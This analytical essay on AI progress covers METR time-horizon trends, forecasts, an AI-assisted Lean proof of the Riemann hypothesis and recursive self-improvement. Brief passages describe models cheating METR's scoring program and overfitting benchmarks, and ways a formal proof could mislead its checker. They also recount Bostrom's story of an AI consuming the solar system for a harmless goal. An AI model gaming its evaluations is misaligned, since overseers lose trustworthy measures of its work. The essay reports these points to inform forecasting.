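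The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. If all the human completion times were twice too long, every horizon would halve, but the slope of the trend would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the slope, but he couldn't test for this bias.

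Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, calls human time a flawed measure of a problem's difficulty. It works better than he allows over most of the range, since METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress look faster than it was. This can't explain the whole acceleration, though, because beyond that stretch the horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 3.3 months. Even the low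 end of Opus 4.6's estimated range implies a doubling about every five months.

The choice of a 50% success rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the model. On METR's chart of 80% horizons, Mythos Preview has a horizon of 4 hours. If the example curve above held at the extremes, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, but it finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. A 50% chance of success is still useful when results are easy to check, as with formal proofs.

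Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR's reviewers then decide whether to change the result. Suppose a model succeeds on half its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and the reviewers reject one success in five. Its success rate falls to 40%, and if the success curve keeps the same shape, its horizon drops from 16 hours to less than 11. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of such decisions can greatly change a model's measured horizon.

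### Clean tasks and real work

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* collects the differences that METR itself lists: a program can score every task, no task involves other people or agents, and few tasks penalise mistakes or require the model to economise on a scarce resource. The people METR timed were also new to each project, and someone who already knew the code would often have been much faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different starting levels.

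Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users.

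Naam argues from these figures, and similar ones from Google, that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold between its contractors and experts in a field, which accounts for only part of the difference. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

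However, the estimated 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates come from drawing METR's curve roughly from two success rates, assuming that each rate applies to the middle of its band of task lengths. The agents therefore seem to have improved at long tasks much faster than they became dependable on short ones. Two points are very little data for a curve, and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. But the figures count against Witkin's conclusion that METR's benchmark "tells us almost nothing", and against reading a 16-hour horizon as two days of dependable work.

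Work that requires judgement is harder to score than code. Newsroom America reports that, for its update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were at least "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capability index.

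### Money, chips and power

An exponential trend continues only while its causes do. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Early gains from scaling up reinforcement learning were cheap because it began as a small part of the total cost, but later gains will be more expensive. If pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning $1 million, spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total by 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the new total by 82%, and a third makes it five and a half times as large.

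Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year has the same difficulty. It means that computing must grow a hundredfold every four years, and cheaper chips can cover only part of that. The rest requires more money, more chip factories and more electricity, and power stations take years to build. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, part of the growth in ability comes from growing budgets, which can't outgrow the economy for long. These limits probably matter more for the forecast of a year-long horizon than for the month-long one, because companies are already building many of the data centres they will use in 2027.

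### Why forecasters are decades apart

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading laboratory, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. According to Naam, the scenario had AI completing tasks several months long by now, on a scale like METR's. The group has since revised its forecasts.

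*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives far later dates. It surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The forecasters with strong records gave a median date of 2047, also assuming the panel agrees before 2100.

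The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AGI arrives only when AI meets that standard in the last of them. In *AI 2027*, progress in one occupation, AI research, leads to progress in the others. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in the slowest occupation were a thousandth of its horizon in software, it would need ten doublings to reach software's current level. That would take a little over three years at a four-month doubling time and almost six years at a seven-month doubling time.

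So the definition could explain several years of the gap, but not more than twenty. The experts are also forecasting a lower level of performance, since the 90th percentile is only the Expert level in the grid by Morris and colleagues, far below superintelligence, yet they expect it much later. The institute itself has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

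Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined this at one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi takes the assessment's estimate of roughly doubled progress to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam finds that the same scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. They could both be right if AI can speed up research considerably without being able to finish long projects on its own.

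## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

METR's scale does not cover unsolved problems, some of which AI systems began to solve in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Within two days Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived.

### What Riemann proposed

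The hypothesis is about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide evenly. They get rarer as numbers grow: there are 168 below a thousand and 78,498 below a million. In 1896 mathematicians proved that a simple formula gives roughly the right count, but the true count wanders above and below the estimate. As Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, Bernhard Riemann had tied the size of this wandering, in 1859, to what mathematicians now call the zeta function:

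ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2 the terms add up to about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a page that Claude wrote for a laboratory at Yale, shows how the function is connected to the primes. Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − p^−s) for every prime p gives the same total. With s = 2, the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 alone give 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24 × 49/48, or about 1.595. Because the sum over every whole number equals a product over only the primes, facts about the function are also facts about primes.

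Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map. Then they ask where it equals zero. Some zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on the vertical line where the first coordinate (the "real part") is one half.

If Riemann was right, the best simple estimate of the number of primes below x is never off by much more than the square root of x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error is less than about 1.1 million. A zero with a real part of 3/4 would let the error grow about as fast as x^(3/4), which is a billion when x is a trillion. Computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros are on the line, but there are infinitely many zeros, so checking more of them could never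 prove the hypothesis.

### Navier–Stokes and the months before

The newsletter Understanding AI dates the start of the run of results to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a moderately famous question. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a much bigger one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

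The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever or can reach infinite speed somewhere in a finite time. The institute would accept a proof of either answer, and a proof of breakdown may include a smooth outside force. Several theorems would therefore count as solutions, and some are stronger than others. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Both results concern an idealised fluid and do not improve weather forecasts.

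Mathematicians are less sure of these results than of the Riemann proof. In late November the news agency AFP reported in Gulf News that OpenAI's proof appeared correct but that nobody had fully vetted it. By December it was still less firmly verified than the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. Credit is also disputed, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on a rival proof. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* mentions complaints that OpenAI relied on earlier researchers more than it acknowledged, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that mathematicians had begun using the proof checker Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a form that others can follow.

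On 6 October OpenAI released some 700 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the full hypothesis. All the zeros in question have real parts between 0 and 1, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that these real parts stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who never expected to see that proved in his lifetime. He called the full proof, which came six weeks later, "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

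### The announcement and the joke

Alpöge finished the proof late on Sunday 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Alpöge writes that "there was a constraint to respect". He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code the day after the shares began trading, and called the timing horrible.

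The note contained no full proof in English. Newspapers repeated Alpöge's remark that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and many readers concluded that no human could ever follow the argument. On 23 November he said on X that the number was a joke and apologised for the confusion. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he also conceded that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He had not wanted to attach a sloppy write-up to this problem, and he could not yet produce a readable one. He stood by the result, though some people thought he was backing away from it. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports his puzzled reply that the proof had passed verification days earlier. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, repeated the page count on 4 December, after Alpöge's apology.

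On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two shorter versions that prove the same theorems. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the more readable version has about 300,000 lines and the compact one 76,000. More than 99% of the original was unnecessary, so its length doesn't indicate how deep the mathematics is.

### What the checkers certify

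In Lean, a statement works like a specification and a proof like a program that has to meet it. A small piece of code called the kernel checks that it does. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this older, completely literal kind of computing with the "fuzzy and statistical" kind behind Claude. The kernel doesn't generate or learn anything, so it isn't generative AI, and most people wouldn't call it AI at all.

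A proof that passes the kernel can still mislead. Its author might prove an easier statement and give it the name of a famous one, add an assumption that supplies the hard part of the proof, or exploit a bug in the kernel. Lean's users were already worried about this eleven months before the announcement. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, one recalled how quickly people had found ways to cheat a proposed system for verified proofs, and another wanted a tool called Comparator tested thoroughly before anyone needed it.

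The checks of 20 and 21 November dealt with all three dangers. For the first, Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Anyone who knows the subject can see that this is the right claim. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.

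To address the second danger, Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. To address the third, people ran the proof through several checkers written independently in different languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they never accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the result.

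In one widely shared attempt at a debunking, a self-described physics graduate student claimed on the first day to have found a fatal flaw. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, traces how AI sceptics spread the claim and finds that the expert checks have all held up. By the start of December, critics had raised terminological and technical points but documented no fundamental error, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

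The theorem is about as certain as any in mathematics. The certificate covers the original hypothesis and a generalised version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider conjectures about other L-functions. It does not explain why the theorem is true, and a checker cannot determine whether the ideas are new or who had them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page account, still incomplete, with help from three companies' models. Longer write-ups exist, but AI wrote much of them, and no independent human has reviewed any of them in full. Even *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) does not derive the central arithmetic estimate.

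The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. The delay concerns credit and procedure, so it is no reason to doubt the theorem.

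### Who did what

The headline "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis" runs several contributions together. Some knowledge of the proof is necessary to separate them.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the argument, divides it into three stages. The first, which contains nearly all the difficulty, shows that a certain weighted sum over primes stays below roughly √x throughout very long stretches of numbers. The second shows that any zero to the right of Riemann's line would make the sum exceed that bound. The third uses a symmetry known since Riemann. The zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line, so if there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

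That stage builds on an idea from Sergei Stepanov, who in the 1960s found a new way to prove an analogous theorem about equations in finite number systems. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, he built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. Counting repeated zeros relies on differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with long chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge singles out one of Claude's suggestions as enough to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs": for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts for primes up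 to a million.

| Contributor | Part in the proof | Generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mathematicians | Stepanov's method, theta lifts, the theory around them, Mathlib and the formal statement | No |
| OpenAI's model | a result of 6 October about a determinant of Stepanov's type, the first entry in Alpöge's timeline | Yes |
| Alpöge | the choice of two ideas to combine, and of the setting in which to combine them | No |
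| Claude | many of the technical steps, including the length of the chain, and much of the Lean code | Yes |
| Lean's kernel and the other checkers | verification of every step | No |

The row for Claude is partly inference. Alpöge writes only that he and Claude formalised the argument, but his timeline covers about six weeks, and a person typing one line a second without a break would need more than six months to type 17 million lines. He also writes that he chose the direction and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

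Although anyone can rerun the check of the proof, nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its discovery, because Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude. Readers therefore have to rely on the word of one Anthropic employee for how he and Claude divided the work. His account is believable, partly because he gives Claude so much credit that he might have claimed himself, but it is also very good advertising for his employer. It would help a great deal to know whether the same model could have found the proof with a less expert guide, or with none.

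Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, report Sutherland's point that the work builds on that of many mathematicians and on years of effort to formalise mathematics. That is true of every modern theorem, and it doesn't make Claude's part small. Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein describes a surprising link between the primes, elliptic curves and theta functions, so the proof seems to meet the second of Tao's conditions. If this is still recombination, then recombination can solve very hard problems.

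### The canary and the homework problem

Three well-known people took the proof as a sign of superintelligence, but they made different claims. Musk made the simplest one. According to NDTV (2026), he said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a post by Yudkowsky, who called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" but didn't say that superintelligence had arrived. He said that people had named the problem in advance over three decades. A sceptic could ask of earlier results whether AI had merely solved the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that doubt doesn't apply to a problem chosen beforehand. He added that the methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes making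 AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, but most of the enrichment work is in the early stages, and the same process line can carry on.

Naming a test in advance prevents cherry-picking, but it doesn't make the test a good one. People named chess in advance too. Understanding AI gives an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that also supports Yudkowsky less than it may seem to. In Bostrom's story, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Bostrom uses the story to illustrate how a harmless goal can have disastrous side effects, not to predict that a machine able to prove the hypothesis would be close to superintelligence. The real proof also needed far less hardware than the AI builds in the story.

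Some AI research does fall under "anything you can definitely test." A program can measure in minutes whether rewritten training code runs faster, and in hours whether a small network learns more from the same data. Reinforcement learning should work on such tasks much as it works on proofs. But a laboratory also has to find out whether an idea that helps a small network will help a huge one, and the only sure test is a training run that takes weeks or months. A company may get only a handful of these results in a year, while a model practising mathematics can have thousands of attempts checked in an afternoon.

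It is also hard to tell whether a new model is better, because the tests are doubtful. Unlike a proof checker's verdict, a benchmark score becomes less reliable when a model optimizes for it, as overfitting on the ARC puzzles and cheating on METR's tasks showed. Yudkowsky's process line therefore certainly includes the engineering side of AI research, but it is much less clear whether it includes choosing what to try next. It is also much less clear how much AI research as a whole would speed up if only the engineering became faster, which the next section discusses.

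Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, argued from the proof's difficulty that models will clearly be able to automate all of AI research. In a post that Hindustan Times reported, he called the proof the pinnacle of human intellectual accomplishment and the discovery of the atomic bomb "a homework problem" in comparison. He said that models had already surpassed the raw cognitive demands of everyday engineering and business in late 2024, when they mastered the AIME mathematics competition, and that they have now surpassed those of nearly every major field.

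Wang's argument works only if difficulty is a single scale, so that a machine that can solve the hardest problems can also solve all the easier ones. Chess is already evidence against that, and so is his own comparison, because building the atomic bomb and proving the Riemann hypothesis were hard for different reasons. The builders of the bomb had to measure how real materials behave and construct factories to separate isotopes, and reasoning alone could not have supplied those measurements. The Riemann hypothesis needed no measurements, and went unproved for 167 years because nobody had the right idea.

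His claim about 2024 is the weakest part. If models have had enough raw intelligence for ordinary engineering since then, they should be doing it by now. Yet the results from OpenAI and Epoch AI showed that they still fail at much real work. Wang answers that models lacked "domain-specific knowledge, context, know-how", and that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". If so, more raw intelligence won't remove the bottleneck, and the proof tells us little about when models will overcome it.

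Part of Wang's argument still holds. Unlike Deep Blue, Claude is a general model, and the habits that a long proof requires (keeping track of a plan, noticing a dead end, trying another route) are useful in many jobs. Some transfer to other work is therefore likely, but Wang's argument depends on nearly complete transfer.

### Cars, cats and things that are easy to check

LeCun replied to Musk on 22 November that if we have superintelligence, it is "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that we still have no car that can drive itself anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, or to what a cat can do.

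People objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first lesson, and that driverless taxis already carry paying customers. Both objections have some merit, but the taxis operate only in selected areas, while "Level 5", the standard LeCun mentioned, means driving on any road in any conditions a person could manage. Still, LeCun is right about Musk's claim, because a system that is superb at number theory and mediocre at much else does not meet Bostrom's definition.

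LeCun's examples are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who was talking about what comes next. They also mix up different technologies. The software that steers a car is a separate system from Claude, built by different companies and trained differently, so its failures show little about the extent of Claude's abilities. Musk and LeCun both judged AI as a whole by particular programs, Musk by the success of one and LeCun by the failures of others. LeCun's deeper objection, that language models learn too little about the physical world, depends on other evidence, which a later section covers.

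Understanding AI offers a better version of the argument from uneven abilities, because it explains the failures as well as listing them. It suggests that the intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models may struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. In mathematics, a checker can reward exactly the right thing, a model can practise on as many problems as its developers can generate, everything it needs can be written down, and a wrong attempt does almost no harm. Planning a wedding has none of these advantages. For example, the couple get only one attempt, and their families may disagree about whether it went well.

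The explanation would also account for why AI succeeded at mathematics before work that looks easier. It doesn't show that AI will keep failing at such work, since developers may find other ways to train models on tasks whose answers can't be checked. Even a lasting weakness at such work would be little comfort if the models' strengths were enough to speed up AI research.

Some mathematicians drew a milder conclusion. Nestor Guillen of New York University told AFP that the back-and-forth Alpöge described made AI look "more like a tool", and he hoped it would help dispel "this idea of the machine god". That description fits the early stages of Alpöge's account better than the end. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP, "I don't think any human was about to find this." Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a rival 940-page proof without AI, but he says it is far from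 ready. Even a superintelligent system could be a tool, because being a tool depends on who sets the system's goals, not on what it can do.

Bridson, who has no AI model to sell, took a view closer to Yudkowsky's. According to Globes, he too compared mathematics to the canary in the coal mine. He said people should no longer underestimate these systems' raw intellectual ability, and he worried about whether they will act as people intend.

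### How big an update

These people disagree about the likelihood ratio. Let H again be the claim that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and E the event that an AI system does most of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Suppose someone gave H a 20% chance beforehand, or odds of 1 to 4. If E is three times as likely when H is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. If E is only 1.2 times as likely, they become 1.2 to 4, or about 23%. Someone persuaded by Wang would pick a ratio of three or more. Someone who thinks that checkable fields are special would pick a ratio near 1.2, because they would consider a proof almost as likely if superintelligence were far off.

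The proof astonished nearly everyone, and it is tempting to think that this alone makes the ratio high. With invented numbers, it is easy to see that it doesn't:

| Chance of E if H is true | Chance of E if H is false | Ratio | A 20% chance of H becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 3% | 1% | 3 | 43% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 1.2 | 23% |

The event is ten times less likely in the lower rows than in the upper ones, but the update is the same because it depends only on the ratio between the two columns. Forecasts of the proof's date don't provide that ratio.

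Those forecasts were certainly bad. The expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 in the week before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July, though Mowshowitz notes that many users don't update their predictions. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. One such miss is only weak evidence against them, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Asked about a 40-day window, Claude itself answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

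These errors do matter indirectly. They were all underestimates of AI progress, as were the errors in forecasting time horizons and ARC scores. Someone who expected the proof in 2050 assumed that AI would improve at hard reasoning more slowly than it did. A forecast that superintelligence is many decades away needs revising if it relies on the same assumption, but the proof barely affects a forecast based on the slow progress of robots or the lack of a way to check answers in most jobs.

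Some people overcorrected. Within a week of the announcement, the probability on a prediction market that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. To justify that change from the Riemann proof alone, a trader would have to think the proof was about 19 times as likely if P versus NP was going to be resolved by then as if it wasn't. Mowshowitz, who is more worried about superintelligence than most, called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

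## AI systems that help build AI systems

Yudkowsky said that the methods behind the Riemann proof could also make AI better at making AI, which restates an idea from 1965. That year, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

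Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, and it is the main route people propose from today's models to superintelligence. Without it, progress depends on human researchers, who take decades to train. Once an AI became good at AI research, a company could run thousands of copies of it at once and leave them to discover whatever else superintelligence requires. This argument could apply much sooner than Good's, which assumed a machine that already outdid people at everything.

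Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so in a loose sense the process began long ago. How much each improvement contributes to the next matters more than when it started.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Suppose that one improvement in AI, of size 1, helps researchers find a further improvement of size r. That one leads to another of size r × r, and so on. The total is

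1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is less than 1, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − r) times the original gain. When r is 0.5, for example, the feedback at most doubles the original gain. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| r | Total after 5 gains | Total after 20 gains | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57 | none |

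It is hard to tell early on which row applies. Researchers with noisy measurements could easily confuse a total of 4.1 with one of 6.1, even though only the first process has a ceiling. r can also change over time, falling if the remaining improvements are harder to find and rising if AI takes over more of the work.

The sum also leaves out time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement and the faster research that results. With r at 1.1, the gains double in size after about seven rounds, which takes about seven years if each round lasts a year, or about seven weeks if each lasts a week.

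If the rounds themselves get shorter, so that the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, then infinitely many rounds fit into two years. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, because the number of rounds becomes infinite at a finite date. Real processes reach some limit first, but people also use the word for any period of runaway progress.

### What the companies measure

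Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evidence therefore has to come from inside AI companies, which have the best data but also an interest in how it looks.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Their ratings may be too high or too low, and outsiders can't easily check them because the work is confidential.

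The index measures who does the work, so it doesn't show how fast the work goes. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Even if Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only a third faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into this limit, since Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

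METR's assessment of Anthropic in October, discussed earlier, estimated that progress had roughly doubled. The two findings may not conflict, because METR looked at a later month and "sustained" is a strict condition. However, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. They also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

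OpenAI's headline measure is whether it has built an "automated research intern". In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of having one by September 2026, and on 6 September OpenAI announced that it had one. The company defines an intern as a system to which people can hand clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would occupy an experienced researcher for several days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate or a limit on human help. Between January and July, people stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

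OpenAI also reported that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure counts the hours that agents run, whether they spend them finding a bug or pursuing a bad idea. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, it therefore doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace. The breakdown by type of work is more informative. The use of agents grew for every kind of research task between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output.

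Dismissing all this as advertising would be too cynical. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at the same time on the dangers of the acceleration. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Companies rarely promote a product by asking for restrictions on it, though a warning can also make it sound powerful.

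### Handing agents a whole research question

Most independent tests of how well AI agents do AI research give them a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small network. Agents now do very well at these tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when agents aren't given a number to improve.

Kirgis's team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables have changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments and web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results.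 The team preferred this to anonymous peer review because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the successes, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected on a second review.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

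The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They proposed sensible hypotheses, close to the researchers' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the table model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal existed. Both could consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to start again. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers ran over the page limit.

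Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have favoured their own approach. The models are no longer the newest, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when run on one of the questions in OpenAI's own software. In Hong's later trial on Epoch AI's real work, newer models also fell below the standard expected of employees.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from Anthropic, which compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing a good next step is easier than running a project for a week, where one early mistake can waste the work that follows.

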